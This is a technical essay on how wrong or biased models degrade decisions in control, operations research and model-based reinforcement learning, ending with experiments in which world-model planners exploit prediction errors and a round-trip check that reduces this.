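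Even careful refitting can miss a better estimate when one wrong model has to serve two targets. Suppose the heater must deliver 4 degrees half the time and 16 degrees the other half. Careful refitting settles at 3.91 degrees per volt. The heater then delivers 1.05 and 16.74 degrees, and the squared errors add up to 9.27. No other estimate fits those two readings better, but an estimate of 3.98 would lead to slightly lower voltages, warming of 1.01 and 16.19 degrees, and a total squared error of 8.96. Refitting cannot find this estimate because it compares models on the voltages already used and ignores how each model would change them.

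*Optimality and sub-optimality of iterative identification and control design schemes* (Hjalmarsson, Gunnarsson and Gevers, 1995) shows that when the model is simpler than the system, alternating between identification and design need not converge even to a local minimum of the achieved cost. This is because, where the iteration settles, a small change of θ inside G in the equation above no longer reduces the error, but the same change would also alter y and u, and that effect is usually not zero. Hjalmarsson, Gevers and colleagues (1998) allow a possible exception when the model and controller are as complex as the system. They also say that the 1995 analysis led them to drop the model and tune the controller's settings directly, in a method that became iterative feedback tuning.

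The practical damage was smaller than the theorem might suggest. An alternating scheme can miss the lowest achievable cost and still greatly improve on the plant's previous policy. According to Gevers, process engineers adopted these schemes within months, because plants already produced large amounts of data under feedback. Most of the improvement came in the first few rounds, and the schemes typically diverged only when engineers kept going after that. The usual advice was to change the controller only slightly each round and to stop early.

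The remaining harm comes from bias, since collecting data under feedback is otherwise a good idea. Hjalmarsson, Gevers and De Bruyne (1996), in *For Model-based Control Design, Closed-loop Identification Gives Better Performance*, studied models whose only error is variance. For some common designs, the best policy to run while collecting data is the ideal policy, which the engineer does not know. But the engineer can use the first part of the experiment to fit an initial model, compute a policy from it, and run that policy while collecting the rest of the data. With enough data, this works better than running the whole experiment without feedback.

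Gevers gives a simulated example in which the model class is again correct. The real system stays stable up to a feedback gain of 2.2. An engineer uses 1,000 measurements to find the largest gain that would be stable for every model within the 95% range of uncertainty. Over 100 repetitions, this gain averaged 1.36 with data from experiments without feedback and 2.04 with data from experiments with feedback, although the output varied equally widely in both.

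### Errors that feedback forgives

A model can be very wrong and still produce a good policy if it is accurate where accuracy matters for the policy, and control engineers can often say where that is.

A signal can be treated as a sum of sine waves of different frequencies. A linear system changes the size and timing of each wave. The loop gain is the factor by which a wave grows or shrinks on one trip through the policy and the system. In most control loops, the loop gain is large for slow waves and small for fast ones. The crossover frequency is the frequency at which the loop gain passes through 1.

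In the closed loop, the output is the target multiplied by GC / (1 + GC). If GC is 100 at a low frequency but the model predicts 50, the true factor is 0.990 and the predicted one is 0.980, so an error of a factor of two hardly matters. At high frequencies, both factors are close to zero. Near crossover, delays in the loop can turn a wave nearly upside down, which makes GC negative. A predicted GC of −0.8 then gives a factor of −4, while a true value of −0.9 gives −9. The true response is more than twice the predicted one, although GC is off by only about a tenth. At −1, the loop is on the edge of instability.

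This is why a model that looks absurd can work well. In Gevers's example, the model's output rises forever under a constant input, so its gain at zero frequency is infinite, while the true gain is 1. But under a policy that multiplies every error by 100, crossover is at about 100 radians per second, where the two gains differ by only 0.005% and the timing differs by about half a degree of phase. By contrast, a model that leaves out a lag of a tenth of a second looks accurate in slow experiments, but at 100 radians per second the lag cuts the real system's gain to a tenth of the model's and delays its output by almost a quarter of a cycle.

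Gevers therefore recommends shaping the bias error so that it is small around the crossover frequency, even if the error in the steady-state gain is huge. The Automatic Control group at Linköping University makes the same point in lecture slides that call feedback both "forgiving" and "demanding". But the crossover frequency depends on the policy, which the engineer has not yet computed from the model. An engineer who already runs a reasonable policy knows roughly where crossover lies, which is one reason the first refit under feedback helps so much.

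The argument requires a linear system, in which behaviour at one frequency does not affect behaviour at another, and feedback strong enough to correct slow errors. Neither condition holds for an agent that chooses one of three actions from predicted payoffs.

### A loss that accumulates

If a policy remains worse than the best one by the same amount at every step, its total regret grows in proportion to time T. In LQR with refitting during operation, regret grows no faster than √T if the model class contains the system.

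Lee, Rantzer and Matni (2024), in *Nonasymptotic Regret Analysis of Adaptive Linear Quadratic Control with Model Misspecification*, studied what changes when the class is slightly wrong. The real system is still linear, but the designer models A and B as a weighted sum of a few given matrices, perhaps learned from similar systems, and estimates only the weights. No choice of weights reproduces the real A and B exactly. A number d measures the mismatch between the given matrices and the right ones. The algorithm computes a certainty-equivalent policy, runs it, refits the weights, and doubles the length of the run each time. If it has to add random noise to its inputs in order to identify the weights, expected regret over T steps is at most

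c₀ log²T + c₁ √T log T + c₂ √d T

where the constants depend on the system and the starting policy. If the system's own noise is enough to identify the weights, the bound improves to

c₁ log²T + c₂ d² T

with different constants. For d = 0.01, the factor √d in the first bound is 0.1 and the factor d² in the second is 0.0001, so whether the weights are easy to identify makes a great difference to how quickly the bias matters. Both bounds require d to be small enough that the biased model still yields a stabilising policy.

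For short runs, a wrong model class can be the better choice because it has fewer numbers to estimate. Lee and colleagues simulated a pole balanced on a moving cart and compared estimating all 20 unknown entries of A and B with estimating only 5 weights. With mismatches of 0.1 to 0.2, the 5-weight model had much lower regret at first but higher regret later. The same happened when they learned the matrices being weighted from five similar carts, which produced a mismatch of about 0.2.

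A designer might get the benefit of both classes by starting with the small one and switching to the full one once the full class gives more accurate estimates than the small one ever can. Lee and colleagues suggest this but leave it to future work. Switching is possible in their problem because the full class is known and contains the real system. A designer working with a nonlinear system, or building a world model of a kitchen, may have no such class.

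### When a wrong model still chooses well

Refitting to a policy's own data can also remove the harm. The earlier system xₜ₊₁ = 2xₜ + buₜ + wₜ, with noise of variance 1 and no cost on inputs, is an example. The engineer is sure that b = 1 and estimates only the coefficient of x, but b is really 0.7. The first policy, u = −2x, has a cost of 1.56, compared with a best possible cost of 1. Under that policy the next state is on average 0.6x. The engineer attributes −2x of this to the input and so estimates the coefficient as 2.6. The resulting policy, u = −2.6x, has a cost of 1.03. Further refits bring the estimate to 2.86 and the cost to 1. Both coefficients in the model are then wrong, but their ratio is right, and the best policy depends only on that ratio when inputs add nothing to the cost.

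*Bad Values but Good Behavior* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024) gives a general condition under which an agent that fits a linear model to the payoffs of a finite set of actions will choose the best action, however bad its predictions are. With a single parameter θ, each action has a value of θ that would match its payoff exactly, and the condition is that every one of these values makes the truly best action look best. Least squares always gives a weighted average of these values, whatever mix of actions the agent has tried, so its estimate also makes that action look best. With d parameters, the condition applies in the same way to the parameter values that exactly match the payoffs of each set of d actions that is enough to determine them.

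In one of their examples, two actions pay 20 and 18, but the model assumes they pay 3θ and θ. Fitting the first payoff gives a θ of about 6.7, and fitting the second gives 18. Both values are positive, and any positive θ makes the first action look better, so the agent always chooses it. The closest model in the class is still wrong by 8.5 on each payoff, though the payoffs differ by only 2. A model class can therefore be wrong by several times the difference between the payoffs and still lead the agent to the better action.

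The example with actions −1, 1 and 2 fails the test. The model chooses the best action, 2, only when θ is positive, but the values of θ that fit the three actions' payoffs are −0.5, −3 and 1. If the payoffs were −0.5, 0.1 and 2 instead, those values would be 0.5, 0.1 and 1. Every mix of data would then lead to action 2, even though the model class would still be misspecified.

When payoffs are noisy, Banerjee and Gopalan prove that an agent which passes the test by some margin, and which explores at random with probability 1/√t on trial t, has regret over T trials that grows no faster than √T. This is consistent with earlier results in which regret grows linearly with time, because those concern the worst payoffs at a given distance from the model class. The test also extends to Markov decision processes, for an agent that fits estimates of long-run value to data from a fixed policy, but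 the condition must then hold in every state and at every stage, which is much more demanding. The test can explain why a poor model worked, but an agent cannot use it in advance to check whether another will, because it requires the true payoffs.

### Fitting for accuracy or for the decision

If the best-fitting model can give a worse decision, one could instead choose the model by the decisions it leads to. For problems where the decision does not affect the data, statisticians have worked out when this helps.

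Suppose a shop orders a product that it cannot store, and each unit short costs three times as much as each unit left over. The cheapest order is the 75th percentile of demand. The shop assumes that demand follows an exponential distribution with an unknown mean, under which the 75th percentile is 1.39 times the mean. If demand is really spread evenly between 90 and 110, the best-fitting mean is 100 and the shop orders 139 units, more than it could ever sell. The best order is 105, which the shop would place if it used a mean of 76, even though that mean describes demand badly.

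*Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of using data to choose a decision. Estimate-then-optimise fits a distribution by maximum likelihood and then computes the best decision for it, as certainty equivalence does. Integrated estimation-optimisation chooses the distribution's parameters so that the resulting decision has the lowest loss on the recorded data. Sample average approximation chooses the decision with the lowest loss on those data without fitting a distribution. When the class of distributions is misspecified and there is enough data, sample average approximation does best and estimate-then-optimise does worst.

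They prove that the order reverses when the class contains the true distribution. The regret of all three methods then shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of observations, but in the limit estimate-then-optimise is the least likely to have regret above any given level. Near the optimum, regret is roughly a quadratic function of the errors in the parameters, and maximum likelihood makes those errors as small as possible for the amount of data. If the shop's demand really is exponential, every observation helps to estimate the mean, while the 75th percentile of past demand depends mostly on the observations near it. With many observations, ordering 1.39 times the estimated mean gives about 36% less regret on average than ordering that percentile.

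The case for fitting the model to the decision depends on how wrong the model class is. A follow-up paper, *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025), derives bounds for finite amounts of data. The integrated method, which fits the model to the decision, improves the two largest terms in the regret when the class is wrong, but fitting first can still be better when the class is nearly right.

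These results assume that demand is the same whatever the shop orders, so the shop can calculate afterwards what any order would have cost. The airline cannot do this, because releasing cheap seats changes who buys full-fare ones. The agent with three actions cannot do it either, because its ten trials contain no payoff for action −1. It therefore has no data to score a model that recommends that action.

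## Whether the control result carries over to learned world models

An agent that plans with a learned world model is in much the same position as the airline with its demand model. It acts on a description of the system that came from data and may be wrong. The case for expecting the same trouble rests on four premises:

1. The agent computes its actions from the model as if the model were true.
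2. The model differs from the real system in the situations that the plan leads to.
3. Such differences can cost much more than the model's average prediction error suggests.
4. The more plans the agent searches through, the worse the difference becomes.

If all four hold, the agent will tend to choose plans that look better in the model than they are. But none of the four holds for every agent, and some of the best theory suggests the opposite.

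### Planning as if the model were true

The first premise describes standard practice. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) write in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that model-based algorithms estimate the system and then optimise the policy by "treating the learned model as if it were accurate". Model predictive control repeats this optimisation at every step.

But some agents do not trust their model completely. In Dyna, real rewards can correct value errors caused by the model, and other agents penalize plans whose predicted outcomes are uncertain. The premise that an agent fully trusts its model therefore depends on a design choice.

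### Errors outside the data

The proportional heater model was wrong even at the voltages the engineer had tested. This kind of bias matters less for world models, because most are large neural networks, which can match almost any pattern where data are plentiful. But a close fit there does not determine what the model predicts outside those regions.

Suppose the engineer replaces the proportional model with a flexible one that joins the readings with straight lines and extends the last line beyond them. Tests at one and two volts gave 1 and 4 degrees of warming, and the new model reproduces both exactly. Above two volts, it predicts another 3 degrees per volt. To get 9 degrees, the engineer applies 3.67 volts, and the heater delivers 13.4 degrees. The true square law also fits both readings exactly, so the data give no reason to prefer it to the straight line.

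*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) proves that this can happen even when the model class contains the truth. In the paper's example, an agency has sent nearly all refugees to city B and very few to city A. Each person's outcome is b times a trait x, whose average is zero, and the city makes no difference. The model has one weight on x that applies in both cities and a second that is added in city B. Because so few people went to city A, the data determine the sum of the two weights but barely constrain either one separately. Regularisation, a standard precaution that favours small weights, splits b evenly between them.

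The model is then right about city B, but for city A it predicts only half the true effect of x. People with negative x seem to do better in A, so the agency sends them there and expects an average gain of about 0.2b, but the real gain is zero. Splitting the data in two and checking the plan with a second model does not help, since both models have the same error. Enough data from city A would remove the error.

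*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a bound with two terms. One measures the model's error on the data, and the other measures how far the policy under evaluation departs from the policy that collected them. A more flexible model class reduces the first term but doesn't change the second. An optimising planner tends to increase the second, because it searches for a better policy than the one that collected the data.

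### How a small error can cost a lot

The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, bounds the difference between a policy's value in the model and its value on the real system. Suppose the rewards are known and lie between 0 and 1, and that for every state and action, the model's next-state distribution is within total-variation distance d of the true one. Then the model's probability for any event one step ahead is off by at most d.

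Let V be the value of a fixed policy on the real system and V̂ its value in the model. Each equals the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Subtracting one from the other gives

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ p̂(s′) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)] + γ Σ [p(s′) − p̂(s′)] V(s′)

where p and p̂ are the real and modelled probabilities of the next state under the policy. Let Δ be the largest gap between V and V̂ in any state. The first term on the right is then at most γΔ. In the second term, V lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), and moving a share d of the probability can change an average by at most d times that range. So Δ ≤ γΔ + γd/(1 − γ), which rearranges to

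Δ ≤ γd / (1 − γ)²

This limits the error in predicting one policy's value. To limit the loss from planning, Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, compare the truly best policy π* with the policy π̂ that is best in the model:

V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)]

The middle bracket cannot be positive, because no policy beats π̂ in the model. Each of the other two is at most Δ, so the planned policy loses at most 2Δ.

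With d = 0.01, the lemma allows a value error of 0.9 out of a possible 10 at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.99 it allows 99 out of 100, and twice that is more than the agent could lose. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) arises because the agent can make an error at every step, and the other because each error can affect all the rewards that follow.

These are worst cases, and Lobel and Parr show that the lemma overstates even those. Its proof adds d at every step, so over a long horizon the errors can add up to more than the whole probability. They instead track how much the real and modelled distributions still overlap, which is at least (1 − d)ᵗ after t steps. The largest possible error is then

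1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − d))

| γ | Highest possible value | Simulation lemma, d = 0.01 | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |

A simple system reaches this limit. An agent receives a reward of 1 per step in a state that the model predicts it will never leave. In reality, it has a 1% chance at each step of moving permanently to a state with no reward. At γ = 0.99, the predicted value is 100 and the true value is 50.3, although the model is right about the next state 99% of the time. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from Lobel and Parr's result that improvements must come from training models differently, because a better proof could not tighten the limit much.

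The lemma assumes the error is at most d everywhere, which is true of few world models, if any. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a version that uses the average error over the states and actions that the policy visits in the model. This version can hold even if the model is badly wrong about states and actions the policy never visits. However, the average error on the training data may be a poor guide to the average error this version uses.

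In another example by Bastani and colleagues, a treatment's benefit rises in proportion to the dose up to 99% of the maximum dose, then drops to zero at the maximum. A researcher with unlimited data from random doses fits a straight line through the origin, with a mean squared error of only 4% of the variance in the outcomes. Because the line keeps rising, the researcher chooses the maximum dose and expects 99.5% of the peak benefit, but the actual benefit is zero.

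Total variation is a poor measure of error for a model that predicts a single next state, because a prediction that is even slightly off gets the maximum error of 1. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) instead uses distance to bound the error of such models. The bound depends on a growth factor, L(1 + K), where L measures how strongly the next state responds to changes in the state and action, and K measures how strongly the policy's action responds to changes in the state. The bound applies only if γL(1 + K) < 1.

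This bound can greatly overstate how errors grow under feedback, because it treats a responsive policy as a source of error even when the policy's responses keep the system stable. In the earlier control example, where the state doubles at each step and the policy is u = −2x, the factor is 2 × (1 + 2) = 6. With b = 0.9, however, an error in the state shrinks to a fifth of its size at each step, because the policy counteracts the doubling.

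### Searching through more plans

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that someone who always picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is right on average, because the highest estimate tends to be one that is too high. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher, so it is overestimated by at least as much. Since the best option's error averages zero, the chosen option's average error is zero or positive.

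If N equally good options have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation s, the chosen one is overrated by an average of 0.85s for N = 3. This average rises to 1.54s for N = 10, 1.87s for N = 20 and 3.24s for N = 1,000, and it keeps growing more and more slowly as N increases.

In this example the overrating does not harm the decision, because all the options are equally good. It also shrinks when the options differ in true value. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the average overrating is 0.54s, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction of the 0.22s they first published. The decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time.

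Search can make the decision itself worse when some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose an agent has a familiar plan that it knows is worth 1. It also considers unfamiliar plans that are all worth 0, but its estimates of their values have independent errors with standard deviation 1. With one unfamiliar plan, the agent wrongly prefers it 16% of the time. With 20, it prefers one of them 97% of the time, and its average reward falls from 0.84 to 0.03. This is model exploitation, in which a planner selects actions that look good only because the model overestimates their value.

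When a planner compares 1,000 action sequences, the errors in its estimates are correlated, because sequences that begin with the same ten actions share the model's errors about those ten. Smith and Winkler point out that such positive correlation reduces the overrating, and if every estimate is too high by the same amount, the ranking does not change. The figures for independent errors are therefore a poor guide to how much a particular world model overrates its chosen plan.

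Bastani and colleagues measured the effect in a simulation of refugee resettlement with 43 locations, designed so that no assignment could raise expected employment. Models fitted to the simulated records still predicted gains of around 60% from the assignments they ranked highest. Published studies that evaluated assignments this way had reported gains of 22% to 75%. The simulation does not show that those gains are false, and one of the research groups, after seeing the criticism, used model-free estimates to establish that its method improved outcomes.

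### What the linear case has that a world model lacks

In LQR, a small model error is guaranteed to worsen the controller's performance only in proportion to the square of the error. This guarantee depends on two features of the LQR problem that a learned world model may lack.

The control result depends partly on linear structure. The same matrices A and B describe the system everywhere, so data from one region reduce the model's error in all the others. A household robot's world model has no such structure, so its accuracy in the kitchen may be little evidence of its accuracy on the stairs.

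The other is a smooth optimum, near which a slightly wrong gain loses almost nothing. But many agents choose among separate options. Suppose the agent that earns 1 per step, with a real 1% chance of falling into the worthless state, could instead take a safe option that earns 0.75 per step forever. At γ = 0.99, the safe option is worth 75 and the risky one 50.3. If the model's estimate of the chance of falling is above 0.34%, the agent chooses correctly and loses nothing. If the estimate is below that, the agent loses the full 24.7. Because the loss jumps at this threshold, an agent can lose nothing from quite a large model error but a lot from a slightly larger one.

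Vernade and colleagues explain that the optimal cost in LQR is also a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the target that never increases as the system runs. Finding the best policy for a linear model therefore also shows that the policy stabilises the model and, by continuity, systems close enough to it. They note that there is no general method for finding such functions in arbitrary systems.

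Errors can do more damage in the linear case in one respect, because the state of an unstable linear system can grow without limit, and so can the cost. When rewards are between 0 and 1, an error can reduce the agent's discounted return by at most 1/(1 − γ).

### Replanning and fresh data

An agent that replans at every step can correct many of its model's mistakes. One example is the doubling system without noise, starting at x = 1, where b is 0.9 but the model has b = 1. The agent plans to apply u = −2 once and then nothing, because the model predicts that the state will then be zero. The real state is 0.2. If the agent keeps to its original plan, the state doubles at each later step and reaches 3.2 by the fifth. If it replans from each new state, the state shrinks to 0.0003 by the fifth step.

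Replanning does not help with mistakes that the agent cannot undo. The agent that takes the risky option will choose it each time it replans until it falls, and then no plan can get it out. Replanning also does not improve the worst case in the simulation lemma, because the lemma already covers policies that respond to the state at every step.

Fresh data can correct the model, and flexibility then becomes an advantage. When the proportional heater model learned only from its latest reading, it cycled forever between two wrong voltages. The engineer who joins readings with straight lines can add the new reading of 13.4 degrees at 3.67 volts without spoiling the fit at one and two volts. The next two attempts give 8.3 and then 8.9 degrees.

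The correction is one-sided, however, because an agent will try a plan it overrates and discover the error, but may never try one it underrates. The agent with three actions, for example, never went back to the best one. A flexible model can still have this problem, because it learns from the outcomes of plans the agent tries.

### The case for planning on the fitted model

The strongest evidence against the transfer argument comes from tabular problems, in which the numbers of states and actions are finite and the agent estimates the transition probabilities for each pair separately. The model class then contains the real system automatically. Chen and colleagues analyse an agent that draws N samples of the next state for every state and action, uses the observed frequencies as its model, and computes the best policy for that model. With high probability, its loss is at most ε in every state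 if N is at least about

1 / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

times a constant and a logarithm. No method can guarantee the same accuracy in the worst case with substantially fewer samples. Certainty equivalence is therefore close to the best possible use of the data here. Standard Q-learning needs more samples in some cases, although it uses less memory, and whether any model-free method can match the optimum everywhere while keeping that advantage is still an open question.

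The simulation lemma guarantees a loss of at most ε only if d is at most about ε(1 − γ)²/2. Estimating probabilities over S possible next states that closely takes roughly S/d² samples, which is more than the theorem requires by a factor of about S/(1 − γ), or 100,000 for 1,000 states and γ = 0.99. Far fewer samples are enough because planning depends on the average value of the next state, and much of the sampling error in the individual probabilities cancels out in that average. If N is smaller than the number of possible next states, the model must assign some of them zero probability, yet the resulting policy can still be nearly optimal.

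The theorem also limits the optimizer's curse. With A actions in each of S states, the planner chooses among Aˢ policies using the same noisy data that caused the model's errors. Chen and colleagues deal with this by considering, for each state, a model in which a fixed payoff replaces that state's samples. With a suitable payoff, the optimal values hardly change, so they are almost independent of the sampling errors in that state. The required N therefore grows only logarithmically with the number of states and actions.

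This agent has the great advantage of being able to sample every state and action equally often, so no plan can lead outside its data. Agents that have to explore for themselves, or that have only a fixed record, lack this advantage. The model-based algorithms that Chen and colleagues show to be optimal in those settings adjust for uncertainty rather than simply treating the model as true.

Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2018) prove in *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes* that, for systems with too many states for a table, model-based methods can need exponentially fewer samples than model-free ones. They construct a family of systems whose runs last H steps. A model-based algorithm that knows the family finds a nearly optimal policy after a number of runs that grows only as a power of H. Any model-free algorithm that uses far fewer than 2ᴴ runs (2³⁰ is more than a billion) has,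 on some member of the family, at least a one-in-three chance of returning a policy that falls short of the best by half the maximum reward.

The gap comes from the information available to each kind of algorithm. The state in these systems has H variables, each depending on only one variable at the previous step, so a model-based learner can learn the rules one variable at a time. Sun and colleagues define a model-free algorithm as one that has access to an observation only through the scores its candidate policies and value functions assign to that observation. In their systems, most of the variables can't be determined from those scores.

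They also point out two limits of the result. A model-free algorithm with a richer set of candidate functions could recover the hidden information, and the result would then not apply to it. The model-based algorithm also needs the true system to be in its model class, which is a stronger requirement than having the best value function among the candidates. Someone building a world model of a road cannot count on meeting that requirement.

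*On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Yang, 2023) relaxes this requirement. Earlier work showed that policy-based methods, which estimate a policy's value by running it, can tolerate large errors in some states if the error is small on average over the states that policies visit. Li and Yang prove that a model-based method can be equally tolerant. Its regret over K runs grows as √K + ζK, where ζ is a bound on that average error, multiplied by a factor that depends on the problem. The method also uses data more efficiently, since halving the target error requires about four times as many samples, compared with eight times for the best policy-based method they cite. But because of the ζK term, a wrong model class can still add regret on every run.

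Their algorithm does not rely on the best-fitting model either. It keeps every model that fits the data reasonably well, plans with the one that predicts the highest reward, and collects data by carrying out the plan. If the plan earns less than predicted, the new data count against that model. The agent therefore tends to choose plans whose rewards are overestimated and learns from carrying them out, which works only if it can tolerate the results.

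## What experiments with learned world models show

Longer search may lead a planner to plans that its model overrates. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) tested this with three published world models by stopping the search at different points and carrying out the plan it had reached. On one task, the share of problems the planner solved rose to 56% and then fell to 39% as the search went on, although the model kept predicting better results. On other tasks, longer searches did little or no harm. In other studies, agents learned difficult tasks entirely inside a learned model.

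### A planner that searches too long

Tian and colleagues tested latent world models. In these models, an encoder turns each camera image into a list of numbers, the latent state, and a predictor computes the next latent state from the current one and the agent's actions. To plan, the agent encodes an image of the goal and predicts the latent state that a sequence of actions would lead to. It rates the sequence higher the closer that state is to the goal's latent state.

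A plan here has 25 actions, so the agent cannot check every possible sequence. Instead, it uses the cross-entropy method, which starts from a broad probability distribution over action sequences. In each iteration, the planner draws 300 sequences, scores them using the model's predictions, keeps the 30 with the best scores and refits the distribution to those 30. After 30 iterations, it has evaluated 9,000 sequences in the model without trying any on the real system, and it returns the mean of the distribution as its plan.

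In the Wall task, the agent must get from one room to another through a door. The world model is DINO-WM, and a simulator serves as the real system. For each of 148 start-goal pairs, Tian and colleagues carried out the plan after every iteration of the search, always from the original start. The success rate peaked at 0.56 after 11 iterations, then fell to 0.39 after 30, and to 0.28 when they let the search run for 60. The predicted cost fell throughout, while the achieved cost rose after iteration 11.

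They also carried out 50 of the candidate sequences from a single iteration and compared their predicted and achieved costs. On average, 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates was also present in their achieved costs at iteration 10, but only 44% was at iteration 20. By then the planner was choosing mostly based on the model's errors. This is the optimizer's curse, and it can compound here because each iteration draws its new candidates from near the previous winners.

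The decline was much smaller with another model, LeWM, which was tested on 200 problems in each of two tasks. The success rate fell from a peak of 0.68 to 0.64 on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, and from 0.80 to 0.77 on TwoRoom, another task with a door.

To compare planners, Tian and colleagues counted the problems that a planner solved at some iteration, then calculated the share of these that its final plan failed. On Wall, the planner solved 122 problems at some iteration, but its final plan failed 64 of them, or 52%. Tian and colleagues repeated the count for thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. Some used MPPI, a related planner that averages the candidates, giving more weight to those with lower predicted costs. In seven combinations, which included all three models and both planners, the final plan failed between 14% and 68% of the problems solved at some iteration.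 In the other six, it failed at most 8%. With LeWM and the cross-entropy planner, the share was 47% on Reacher, where the agent controls the joints of an arm, but only 8% on PushT, where it pushes a block.

This count somewhat overstates the harm, because it includes problems that a plan solved by luck in a single iteration. On Cube, the planner lost 16% of the problems it had solved at some point, but its final success rate was only 4 percentage points below its peak. Luck cannot explain much of the fall on Wall, because stopping after 11 iterations would have solved about 25 more problems than finishing the search.

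### Telling a bad plan from a good one

The model's predictions gave almost no warning of these failures. Tian and colleagues tested several warning scores by measuring how often each rated a failing plan as more suspicious than a working one, where 50% is chance. The predicted cost scored 51% on Wall and 55% on Cube. The distance from the predicted end state to the nearest training example scored 47% and 46%, and the best of several other novelty measures reached 63%. The planner had selected every plan because its predicted future ended at the goal, so the predicted futures of failing plans looked as realistic as those of working ones.

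On Wall, many failing plans contained actions larger than any in the training data, and limiting actions to the range of the data raised success from 0.39 to 0.52. On Cube, only 3% of the actions were outside that range. Limiting actions to it did not reduce the share of lost problems, because the planner had combined actions within the range into sequences that the model mispredicted.

Tian and colleagues' remedy, the round-trip check, compares a plan with its own predicted future. They train a small network on recorded data to estimate, from two successive latent states, what the agent did between them. They then apply this network to the states that the world model predicts for a candidate plan. If the plan calls for a large movement but the predicted states look like the result of a small one, the planner adds a penalty:

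new cost = ĉ + λr, with r = (1/H) Σ ‖g(ẑₜ, ẑₜ₊₁) − s(aₜ)‖²

Here ĉ is the predicted cost, H the number of predicted steps, ẑₜ the predicted latent state at step t, and g the small network's estimate. Each step covers a block of five actions, aₜ, whose sum is s(aₜ). The weight λ scales the penalty to the spread of predicted costs among the candidates.

The check uses the sum of the actions because two states five actions apart contain little information about the individual actions. An agent that moves one unit and then three ends up in the same place as one that moves three units and then one. On TwoRoom, a network could explain 96% of the variation in the sums but none of the variation in single actions.

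The check switches the planner from a failing plan to a working one whenever the failing plan's penalty is larger by more than its advantage in predicted cost, so it does not have to identify every bad plan. On Wall, it raised the final plan's success rate from 0.39 to 0.76, compared with 0.64 for a penalty based on single actions and 0.61 for a penalty on disagreement among five predictors. It also cut the share of lost problems from 52% to 10%. It added between 0.2% and 3.1% to planning time and needed no change to the world model.

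The check brought no significant gain, and sometimes made results worse, when the planner lost few problems without it. For the third model, JEPA-WM, adding the check lowered success on PushT from 0.67 to 0.52. A developer therefore needs to measure how many problems a planner loses before deciding whether to use the check.

### The faulty labels in the Wall data

Much of the trouble on Wall came from a mistake in the data. In the recorded images, the agent moves two units for every unit of action, but the recorded position changes by only one. The model learned both rates, so it predicted only half the true change in position for each action. The planner therefore chose actions that were too large. The model's validation error still looked normal, as one would expect if the held-out recordings contained the same mistake.

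When Tian and colleagues corrected the positions and trained the model a little further, success rose to 0.82 and the share of lost problems fell to 5%. The same extra training on the original labels made little difference. The model's original error was bias, since training on more recordings with the same labels would have produced the same wrong rate.

The steep decline on Wall is therefore weak evidence about world models that learn from sound data. Cube and Reacher are better evidence of a general problem, because they use other data and the cross-entropy planner still lost 16% of the problems it had solved on Cube and 47% on Reacher. The Wall result does show that a model with a normal validation error can still produce plans that fail. The mistake was in published data, and Tian and colleagues traced it only after seeing the plans fail.

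### What replanning changes

The figures so far come from agents that search once and then carry out the whole plan. Most benchmarks instead let the agent replan.

| Success rate | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search, best iteration | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| One search, all 30 iterations | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| One search, with the round-trip check | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Replanning | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
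| Replanning, with the round-trip check | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.87 |

On Wall, replanning almost removes the need for the check. The agent's first plan solves 54% of the problems, and its second brings the total to 88%. The published procedure for this task also happens to stop each search after 10 iterations, just before the plans start to get worse. On Cube, replanning helps less, and the check still adds 11 percentage points. A benchmark that reports only success with replanning can therefore hide how often a single search goes wrong, which matters most when the agent cannot undo a bad plan.

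### Good predictions and poor control

Researchers had noticed the gap between prediction and control years before Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named it "objective mismatch" in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*.

They traced the problem to an assumption that AI researchers had inherited from system identification. In the textbook version, an engineer designs experiments that cover all the system's states and inputs, so the model is accurate enough for any task. A learning agent, however, collects most of its data while pursuing one goal. In practice the difference is smaller, because process engineers who refitted their models under feedback also used data from near their current policy.

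Lambert and colleagues trained 1,000 models of a pole balanced on a cart and 2,400 models of the "half cheetah", a simulated two-legged runner. For each model, they measured the likelihood it assigned to a set of recorded transitions and the agent's average reward over ten trials when planning with it. If better prediction always meant better control, the correlation between likelihood and reward would be close to 1.

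| Data used to score the predictions | Cart and pole | Half cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Runs by an expert policy | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| Runs by the learning agent | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Samples from all states and actions | −0.06 | 0.19 |

For the cart and pole, the correlation disappears when the data include many situations that never arise under a good policy. The half cheetah does not follow this pattern. Lambert and colleagues link its low correlation on expert data to early trials in which the cheetah got into a position it could not recover from.

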